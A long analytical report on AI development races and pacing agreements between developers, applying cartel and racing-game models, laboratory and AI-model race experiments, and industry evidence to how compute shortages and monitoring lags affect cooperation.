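If a rival releases its next model late, it may be short of chips or holding back out of caution. A rival short of chips will probably speed up as soon as it gets more, while a cautious one may stay slow if others do too.

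For example, suppose developer A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B is pacing, and a 40 percent chance that a shortage has hit B. B's release will be late if B is pacing, but if B is racing, it will be late only if the shortage has hit. A late release then raises A's estimate that B is pacing from 50 to 71 percent. If A also learns that B still has all its chips, the estimate rises to 100 percent. If A learns instead that B has lost chips, the estimate goes back to 50 percent, because B would have been late whether it was pacing or racing.

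A can therefore use data on B's compute to judge how much to infer from the delay. A still wouldn't be certain, since B could be keeping a strong model for internal use.

AI developers can mistake a shock for cheating, as firms can in Green and Porter's model, when the shock hits developer A harder than developer B. A falls further behind and may suspect that B has secretly sped up. If A responds by racing, it punishes B even though B kept its word.

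A false alarm also does more harm in AI than in a cartel. A price war temporarily reduces profits. If racing carries a hazard of 0.4 a year, one year of it carries a 33 percent chance of disaster. Developers therefore have a strong reason to investigate before they retaliate, but a rival that expects them to hesitate has more to gain from cheating.

### Why good times are tempting

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) removes the uncertainty by assuming that every firm knows current demand and sees what its rivals do. Firms threaten to compete forever if anyone cheats. The one-off gain from cheating is larger in a boom because there are more customers to take, but the future cooperation a cheater would lose is worth the same as at any other time, since next year's demand doesn't depend on this year's.

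In another version of Rojas's game, cheating earns an extra 1.4 when demand is low, 5 when it is medium and 17 when it is high. Cheating also forfeits future cooperation worth 15.96, so it is profitable only when demand is high. Students behaved much as the theory predicts. Cooperation dropped in all six high-demand rounds and recovered straight afterwards.

Firms that can set any price can avoid the breakdown. In the earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), the cartel lowers its price in a boom until firms no longer gain by cheating. Punishment never happens, because every firm can see demand and none mistakes bad luck for cheating.

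A chip shortage could strain a pacing agreement in two ways. During the shortage, developers may misread each other's progress. When chips become plentiful again, a developer may gain more from briefly speeding up than at any other time, so the end of a shortage could be riskier for the agreement than the middle.

This second worry is stronger if the plentiful chip supply is temporary. If developers expect it to last, future cooperation may also become more valuable. Rojas cites later work by Bagwell and Staiger (1997) in which demand follows a different pattern over time and Rotemberg and Saloner's result reverses.

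More information can make cooperation harder. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* gives the example of two sellers who each take either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If they don't know the weather, they can agree to bring different goods and avoid undercutting each other. A forecast of sunshine gives both a reason to bring ice cream. Similarly, developers could use a reliable forecast of chip deliveries to work out when they would gain most from breaking an agreement, whereas data on past losses would help them trust each other.

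### How far firms go when each can see the other stop

Cartel models leave out the danger that makes restraint in AI valuable. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. It also risks a disaster that would destroy both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm has gone. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

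A firm gains from going a little further as long as the proportional rise in its profit exceeds the hazard. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leading firm always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where this condition stops being true for a firm whose rival never advanced. The upper limit is where it stops being true for a firm that is level with its rival and wrongly assumes the rival will go no further.

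Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and want to stop too.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market. When they are level, each firm's profit rises at a rate of 0.8 per unit of its own progress. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.8 after about 3.5 units of progress, which is the upper limit on how far the firms go. The lower limit is about 1.9 units. If the firms learn that the hazard is twice as high at every stage, the limits fall to 1.7 and 0.9, so the news roughly halves how far they go. Tan, by contrast, expects a warning shot alone to change little.

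The effect can reverse if the danger remains after development stops, as it would if existing models stayed dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then stops only if

$$\text{proportional gain in profit}\;\le\;\frac{\text{rise in hazard from further progress}}{\text{discount rate}+\text{current hazard}}$$

Suppose a little more progress raises profit at a rate of 0.3 and the hazard at a rate of 0.1, and the discount rate is 0.1. If the current hazard is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, which exceeds 0.3, so the firm stops. If news reveals that the hazard is 0.3 higher at every stage, the current hazard becomes 0.4 and the right-hand side falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, so the firm carries on. It already expects to lose everything before long, so a little extra danger matters less. Whether bad news slows a race therefore depends partly on whether stopping would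 make anyone safer.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger its rival creates.

In the paper's numerical example, the hazard rate during a race is 1 per unit of time. If that unit is a year, a race has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within the first year. If both firms stop at once, each can expect total future profits worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, the figure is 1.18 times. If one stops and the other never does, the one that stopped can expect 0.74 times its current annual profit.

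Even slow detection helps, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay is longer than 15 years. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they may keep racing for a time and go past the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this overshoot shrinks toward zero as detection gets faster.

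### Trust, and why faster detection can first do harm

The 15-year figure assumes that each firm knows the other would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that fears its rival will never stop. In AI, such a rival could be a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

They find three levels of trust:

- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
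- With medium trust, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- With high trust, stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise be too likely to hold out. This limits the chance that two willing firms race forever.

Faster detection can move firms from medium trust to low trust. The table uses the same example, but each firm now thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The figures are expected future profits as multiples of current annual profit.

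| Average delay | Stop at an agreed date | Keep going until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive, a firm does best to stop at the agreed date, because waiting would mean years of dangerous racing. If proof takes one year, waiting is better, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first isn't worthwhile at that delay either, so both race forever. If proof takes six months, stopping first is barely worthwhile, because the firm can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough.

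Even then the improvement is small. Two willing firms could still have up to a 90 percent chance of racing forever. That chance would be below 1 percent if each firm thought there was an even chance that the other was willing.

How much trust firms need depends heavily on the other numbers in the example. With a one-year delay, they escape the low-trust zone once each believes there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other is willing. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the discount rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1, that threshold rises to 58 percent. The example is therefore good evidence that faster detection can backfire, but it can't be used to estimate how much trust real developers need.

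### When pacing can last

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed Amodei's public call for pacing in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down, pause and speed up again at any time. Capability can rise at a speed of at most 1, while safety work raises a safety threshold at a speed of $g < 1$. Both firms face a hazard of disaster only when the leading firm's capability exceeds that threshold.

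Firm 1's profit at each moment is $e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two firms' capabilities. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate $\beta$.

Pacing slows a leader more than a laggard. A leader on the safety threshold advances only at the threshold's speed, $g$, while the laggard goes at full speed until it catches up. After that, both advance at $g$.

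If the hazard above the threshold is a constant, $\lambda$, two cutoffs determine what can happen:

| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing |

Racing is faster than pacing by $1-g$. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, because the rival's progress offsets part of its own. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so no agreement to pace can last. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up the full $(1-g)\alpha$, because its choice doesn't change the rival's speed. If the hazard is above this higher cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

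Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm has a small lead. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races and 0.340 if it slows down until the laggard catches up and the laggard then keeps racing. By the same formulas, its payoff is 0.370 if the laggard joins it in pacing. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance that the laggard will join it is above about 17 percent. It risks fairly little by doing so, but its lead in this example is small.

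### A compute shortage in the pacing model

This report applies Fudenberg and Koh's model to a compute shortage, a case they do not model. Suppose $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ and the hazard is 0.4. The hazard is then below both cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, so racing is the only remaining outcome.

Now suppose a shortage cuts both firms' top speed to $v$. If time runs in units that make the top speed 1 again, the safety speed becomes $g/v$ and the hazard becomes $\lambda/v$. Converting back to ordinary time gives the new cutoffs:

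$$(v-g)(\alpha-\beta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(v-g)\alpha$$

Only the difference between top speed and safety speed matters.

| Situation | Top speed | Safety speed | Cutoffs | What can last at a hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Only racing |
| Shortage slows development only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.6 | Racing or pacing |
| Shortage slows both by a fifth | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.8 | Racing or pacing, but only just |
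| Shortage slows safety work more | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 and 1 | Only racing |

A shortage can therefore make pacing possible by reducing what firms gain from racing. It has no such effect if it slows safety work as much as it slows development. In this example, pacing becomes impossible again if safety work slows by more than a fifth.

Even in the favorable case, firms that were racing before the shortage could keep racing. To stop, each would need a reason to expect the other to stop too, such as a public agreement. Both would also need to know that the shortage had slowed them both. If A thinks B can still develop at full speed, A may conclude that B would break any agreement because it has so much to gain from racing.

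The calculation also treats the shortage as permanent. If firms know that top speed will return to 1 next year, they also know that pacing will collapse then. A threat to race in response to cheating does little to deter firms that expect to race soon anyway. A brief shortage would probably be a weaker basis for an agreement than the table suggests.

### The longest delay that pacing can survive

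Fudenberg and Koh also examine a version where a firm can hide its newest models. A rival sees a model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed monitoring lag, $L$. A firm that starts racing therefore builds up a lead before its rival can respond. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough that this lead isn't worth the danger.

Their condition is simple to solve for a constant hazard. If the discount rate is $r$, let $a=r+\lambda-\alpha v+\beta g$ and $b=r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)v$. Pacing can last if

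$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}\;\ge\;\frac1a-e^{-aL}\left(\frac1a-\frac1b\right)$$

The left-hand side is the value of pacing, and the right-hand side is the value of racing against a rival that notices only after the lag and then races too. Both are expressed as multiples of the firm's initial rate of profit.

Here are the longest lags when the shortage has cut top speed to 0.8 and left the safety speed at 0.5. The discount rate is 3, as in Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and one unit of time represents a year.

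| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None |
| 0.4 | 1.9 months |
| 0.5 | 5.1 months |
| 0.6 or more | Any lag |

A fairly small rise in the hazard makes a big difference, so credible news of danger could help developers keep an agreement that they can check only slowly. Faster checking could also help them keep it when the danger is moderate.

The exact lags in months deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 3, a firm values a dollar it will receive in a year at 5 cents now. Lowering the rate to 1.5 raises the longest lag that pacing can survive at a hazard of 0.4 from 1.9 to 4.7 months, because more patient firms care more about the long race that would follow if they cheated.

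Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. This is consistent with their earlier warning in *Racing to Ruin*, where faster detection does harm because firms fear that a rival will never stop. The model of hidden capabilities has no such rival.

That model also assumes a hidden AI is harmless and unprofitable until its developer deploys it. But developers use unreleased AI systems for research, so a hidden lead can start to compound immediately, and internal use can also cause accidents.

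### Why a pause gets harder to police

The lag that pacing can withstand may also shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of compute keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the more chips a country would have if it secretly resumed work, and the less time the other country would have to respond before the cheater reached the frontier.

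In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would never be worth making if monitoring cost twice as much.

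The pressure is greater when the follower has as much compute as the leader. Such a follower, if six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an assumed speed of compute growth. By the same equations, a shortage that stopped both countries' compute from growing would pause the countdown to these dates until chip deliveries resumed, because a cheater would gain nothing by waiting. As with Rotemberg and Saloner's booms, an agreement made during a shortage might need tighter monitoring just as the shortage ends.

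### Two firms, a known threshold and safety work that arrives by itself

All of Fudenberg and Koh's results are for two firms. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, restraint is harder with more firms, because a cheater can take every other member's customers. If demand is steady and firms value each round's profit at three quarters of the previous round's, at most four firms can hold the monopoly price. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops, but trust is harder to establish. If a developer has four rivals and thinks each is 90 percent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 66 percent. One holdout can keep the danger going, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead.

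Pacing also requires a leader to let the developers behind it catch up. American developers might do this for each other, but probably not for Chinese developers that are several months behind.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows where the safety threshold is. In the model, both firms can see it and know exactly how fast it moves, but real developers disagree about it. Suppose A thinks safety work is advancing at 0.5, while B thinks it is advancing at 0.6 and sets its pace accordingly. B is keeping the agreement as it understands it, but A sees a rival going too fast. Even if each firm can see everything the other does, A can't tell whether B is cheating or just has a different estimate, which is a version of Green and Porter's problem.

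News of danger can also mean two things in this model. It may show that the hazard above the threshold is higher than firms thought, which favors pacing, or that the threshold is lower than they thought, so that they are already above it. In the second case, they would have to pause until safety work caught up, losing growth while still facing the danger. In the shortage example, with a hazard of 0.4 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms would accept a pause of at most 17 days. If safety work needed longer than that, they would race.

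Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety work advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, developers can speed it up by giving it a larger share of their compute. When both countries commit to extra safety research, and each can verify that the other is doing it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

The same change would matter a lot in the shortage example. If pacing firms used their spare chips to raise the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The hazard of 0.4 would then equal the upper cutoff, and any further safety progress would make pacing the only lasting outcome. If firms that expected a race took chips away from safety work and its speed fell to 0.3, racing would be the only lasting outcome. Two industries with the same chips and the same danger could therefore end up with one pacing and the other racing, depending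 on how each firm expected the other to use its compute.

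## Experiments and simulations of AI races

In the models above, the effect of a shared shock depends on what developers do when they fall behind or see a rival speed up. Nobody can test this on AI companies directly, so researchers have run simplified races with paid volunteers, AI models and role-playing experts. Economists have also used laboratory experiments to study how competitors respond when budgets or demand change for everyone.

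### A race with safe and unsafe moves

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, analyzes the choices of 338 people who played a 20-minute online game. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

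Unsafe also earned more points in each round, whatever the rival did:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so players didn't know which round would be last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

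Choosing Unsafe could hurt a player only at the end of the race. A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no risk, and one player's setback never hurt the other.

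Both players in a pair had the same maximum risk and knew it from the start. Comparing the groups therefore shows how people race when the danger is higher for everyone, but not how they react when the danger rises during a race.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, and each can expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Compared with always choosing Safe, an all-out race therefore leaves both players much worse off in the two riskier groups, but slightly better off in the group with the lowest risk.

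### More danger, same behavior

In Domingos and Han's experiment, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent. Contrary to a second preregistered prediction, people who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

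The two groups had 105 and 136 people, too few to rule out a difference of about six percentage points. But Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more, can produce a far bigger difference. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the model's main settings, Unsafe moves fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. Domingos and Han got the model to fit their data better by assuming that players copy successful strategies only weakly and often switch strategies at random.

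The lack of response is surprising because players in this game bear all of the danger they create, whereas the disaster in Tan's model is shared. People in the experiment therefore had a private reason to slow down, but they mostly ignored it. If developers behaved the same way, news that an already serious danger was even worse would do little to slow them.

Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups in a direct comparison. However, it played later than the others, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. The difference was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude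 to risk. There is therefore only weak evidence that people are more careful when the danger is substantial than when it is small.

### The rival's last move and the score

After their registered predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found in an exploratory search like this are more likely to be flukes, so they need to be replicated in a new experiment.

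Players responded most clearly to their rival's last move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had just chosen Safe. This may partly reflect pairs in which both players chose Unsafe often throughout. When Domingos and Han used a statistical model that gives each pair its own general tendency, the estimated effect of the rival's move was less than half as large for a player who had just chosen Safe, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

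If developers also respond to each other's moves, a shock could speed up companies it barely affected. A developer that lost many chips might cut safety to keep up, and a rival that lost none might then do the same.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 21 percent. This fits the theory that players who are behind take more risks, but the effect is statistically significant only if the regression also includes the player's first move. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the same regression shows the opposite, with each step of lead raising the odds by 28 percent. In a simpler regression that averages over these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

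Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who like choosing Unsafe. This can hide any caution that comes from having a lead. Pham and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. To measure the effect of position properly, an experimenter would have to put some players ahead at random. A shock that hit two players unequally in the middle of a race would do this.

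### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Domingos and Han, had seven AI models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. The models differed enormously over the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of moves that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
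| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the two other Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the program's predictive information for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 responded to the shared danger far more sharply than the volunteers did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

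A model can make plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked for this by giving 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always looked up the payoff for a single round correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time, updated that state correctly after a new move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The stronger models among the seven probably do much better, but Pham and colleagues didn't give them the same test.

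Even a model that followed the game perfectly would be a poor substitute for a company, because its choices depend heavily on how the experimenter describes its role. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model they tried. An experimenter could therefore get almost any result by choosing the description. Two copies of one model are also much more alike than two rival companies are, and neither copy has investors to satisfy or a business to lose.

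These results are still a useful warning against relying on averages. Two groups can choose Unsafe equally often but respond to a shock quite differently, because one bases its choices on its rival and the other on the risk.

### Intelligence Rising

People who work on AI might behave differently from online volunteers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build extremely powerful AI. Three facilitators ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

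Four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they divide their AI research effort among projects and choose up to two other actions, such as recruiting researchers or proposing a treaty. They can keep their choices secret. All teams commit before learning what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

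Players consistently tried to accumulate researchers, data and compute. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the teams trust each other less. In about a third of the more recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, which included seizing its chip factories. Because a rival caused that shock and it hit Western companies hardest, the mistrust that followed is weak evidence of how developers would react to a shortage that nobody created on purpose.

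In Gan's model, developers slow down if they all publish their findings immediately. But in games of Intelligence Rising where the teams made all their research public, the companies almost always raced anyway. This is some evidence that openness alone isn't enough to slow a race, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often companies raced when research was secret.

Only a few games included an agreement to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI jointly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that defections were "common" and that usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. They don't report how many agreements were made or broken, so the rate of cheating can't be calculated.

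The design of the game may also have encouraged cheating. After the teams reached an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply or defect, which reminded players that cheating was an option. Many agreements also came near the end of a session, when teams had little future cooperation to lose by cheating.

No team delayed releasing its most powerful AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. This is consistent with the fear that companies won't voluntarily stop at the last moment. But players in a game may want to see how the story ends, and they face no consequences if it ends badly.

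The evidence from Intelligence Rising consists mostly of the facilitators' recollections. They filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper with one colleague. Players built up research capacity, which is unsurprising because the rules reward teams for doing so. The game is useful for finding out what informed people might try in a crisis, but it can't show how often real developers would do it.

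### When every competitor's budget changes

Laboratory contests give firmer numbers but leave out safety. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) had students at a British university compete in groups of three under the raffle formula. The prize was 180 tokens, and each group played 25 rounds. Everyone in a session had the same budget in each round and kept whatever they didn't spend.

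The budget was 90, 180 or 540 tokens, depending on the session. In equilibrium, each player spends 40 tokens in all three cases, because even the smallest budget is more than enough. Actual spending was quite different:

| Budget per player | Average spending per player | Total spending by the group |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46.4 | 139 |
| 180 | 69.5 | 209 |
| 540 | 45.9 | 138 |

With a budget of 180 tokens, the average group spent more on the contest than the prize was worth. Cutting the budget from 540 to 180 tokens raised spending by about half, while cutting it from 180 to 90 lowered spending by a third. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since 29 percent of the bids in the 180-token sessions were above 90.

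Baik and colleagues think that players with 540 tokens spent less because they felt rich and cared less about winning. To test this, they gave other students a budget of 180 tokens and a one-time payment of 360 more that they couldn't spend on the contest. Average spending fell from 69.5 to 46.6, as this explanation predicts. But the explanation also relies on players disliking risk, and a separate measure of their attitudes to risk didn't predict how much they spent.

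If developers behaved like these students, a shortage that left them with just enough money or compute to compete hard might intensify a race. But developers may well behave differently. Each student had the same budget throughout, so none experienced a cut, and people who lose something may react differently from people who never had it. Developers also can't save an unused month of computing time as the students saved their tokens, although they can use it to serve customers.

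### When demand changes during the game

Rojas's cartel experiment, described in the previous section, comes closer to a shock in the middle of a contest, because demand changed from round to round and always affected both players. Cooperation recovered after each boom, which is encouraging for agreements between AI developers because it suggests that a brief temptation need not ruin cooperation for good.

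Feinberg and Snyder (2002), in *Collusion with secret price cuts*, studied demand shocks that players could mistake for cheating and concluded that these shocks interfere with collusion. In an earlier draft of the cartel study, Rojas cautions that Feinberg and Snyder had too few data points for a clear interpretation. The same draft describes experiments by Holcomb and Nelson in which the experimenter randomly changed a rival's output half the time. Players colluded more when the experimenter left the choices alone.

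Together, these experiments give reasonable support to the idea in Green and Porter's model that cooperation suffers when bad luck can look like cheating. They don't show how an unequal shock affects cooperation, because neither player in Rojas's game could be ahead, and changes in demand always affected both players equally.

### What volunteers can show about companies

The winner of Domingos and Han's race received £2, and the students in Baik and colleagues' study earned about £13 for an hour. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, and their managers can spend weeks discussing a decision that a volunteer had to make within two minutes. Small stakes could make volunteers more reckless than managers, but also less eager to win. We can therefore infer almost nothing about companies from the exact percentages.

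The direction of an effect is more informative than its size, especially if it appears in several kinds of games. If people who understand the rules and earn real money don't respond to an incentive as a model predicts, there is less reason to assume that companies will. Companies might still respond more strongly because they employ people to analyze incentives. The finding that people react to a rival's unsafe move seems more likely to apply to companies than the finding that people ignored extra danger, because managers would probably study a 90 percent chance of losing everything more carefully than someone playing for £2.

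Domingos and Han's game also leaves out harm to others. Only the player who takes the risk can suffer the setback, so the game can't show how people act when a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

The missing experiment would start with a similar race and, halfway through, reduce how far both players could move each round. Each player's loss would have a common part and a random private part. Some players would see only their own loss, some would also learn the common part, and others would see their rival's loss or progress. A comparison group would race without the reduction. The experimenter would ask players to guess their rival's loss, then record whether those who wrongly believed they had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often. In some races, a disaster would cost both players their earnings.

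Parts of this design already exist. In Dechenaux and Mago (2025), *Contests with revisions*, one player may learn how much the other has spent and can then change their own spending. This setup could be adapted to a race in which developers sometimes learn about a rival's chip purchases.

*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) varied how quickly players could react to each other in a market with noisy prices. Reacting quickly leaves a cheater less time to profit, but it can lead players to punish each other on too little evidence. Adding a similar delay to the race would show whether a shorter monitoring lag helps after a shock or causes more false alarms.

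Such an experiment would need about 350 people in each group, roughly three times as many as Domingos and Han had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in Unsafe moves. This estimate assumes that individual choices would vary as much as they did in their race.

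## Evidence from other industries hit by shared shocks

Laboratory volunteers have little to lose, but economists have also measured how real companies responded when the same outside change hit many of them. Most of these studies compare firms that were hit hard with firms that were hit lightly. This helps separate the effect of the change from everything else that happened in the same years, but it also removes any effect that was the same for every firm. If a shock made all firms cut research by 10 percent, the comparison would not detect the cut. The studies are therefore better evidence about how a firm's exposure and position affect its response than about how much a shared shock changes a whole industry.

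### Firms near the frontier and firms far behind

Most of the contest models predict that competitors try hardest when they are level. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) tested a related idea on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

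Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. By one set of estimates, it peaked where margins averaged about 5 percent of sales and was roughly a third lower where margins were 10 percent or 1 percent.

They explain this by whether a firm is level with its rivals or behind them. When two firms are level, stronger competition reduces what both earn, so each has more to gain from pulling ahead. A firm that is behind already earns little, so stronger competition mainly reduces what it would earn by catching up, and it tries less hard to do so. The data fit two other predictions of this theory. Technology gaps were wider in more competitive industries, and patenting rose and fell more steeply with competition in industries where firms had similar technology.

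The main difficulty in measuring how competition affects innovation is that innovation also affects competition, since a successful inventor can charge more. Aghion and colleagues therefore used privatizations, the European single market and decisions by the competition authority, which changed competition at different times in different industries. Their curve relating innovation to competition hardly changed. But the data are averages for only 17 industries, so they can't show directly that laggards cut back on innovation. The theory is also of little use for predicting what an AI leader would do, because in the model a firm that is one step ahead gains nothing by going further.

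A second study, *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2007), looks at how existing producers responded when foreign companies opened new plants in their industry. It covers 5,161 British establishments between 1987 and 1993 and compares industries whose productivity was close to American levels with industries far behind them.

When new foreign entrants' share of an industry's workers was half a percentage point higher, existing establishments' productivity later grew 2 percentage points faster in industries near the frontier, 0.7 points faster in the middle of the range, and 0.6 points slower in industries far behind. These effects are large compared with average growth of 1.1 percent. Patents at 174 listed companies followed the same pattern, which suggests that the existing firms weren't just copying the entrants.

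Foreign firms choose which industries to enter, so this study also relies on policy reforms that made entry easier. A bigger problem for this report is that the study measures the position of each industry, not each firm. The best British firm in a backward industry counts as far behind, even if it leads all its British rivals. The effects were stronger among establishments more likely to lead their industry, which is encouraging, but the study is still only indirect evidence about a leader and a laggard competing with each other.

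### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

China's export boom hit manufacturers in Europe and the United States at about the same time, and two prominent studies of it reached opposite conclusions.

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) studied firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. To separate the effect of imports from other causes, it used the removal of quotas on particular products after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Innovation rose within the firms most exposed to Chinese imports, even though the imports reduced profits and employment. A working-paper version attributes about 15 percent of Europe's technological upgrading to Chinese competition, with about half of that coming from changes within firms and half from jobs moving to more advanced firms.

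One explanation for the rise in innovation among firms facing cheap imports is "trapped factors", meaning workers and equipment that can't easily move to other firms. When imports make a firm's old products less profitable, the firm gives up less by using those workers to develop new ones. AI developers could face something similar if demand for their services fell while they were locked into long contracts for chips. They would then give up less revenue by using the spare chips for research. A chip shortage has the opposite effect, because every chip becomes more valuable in its other uses.

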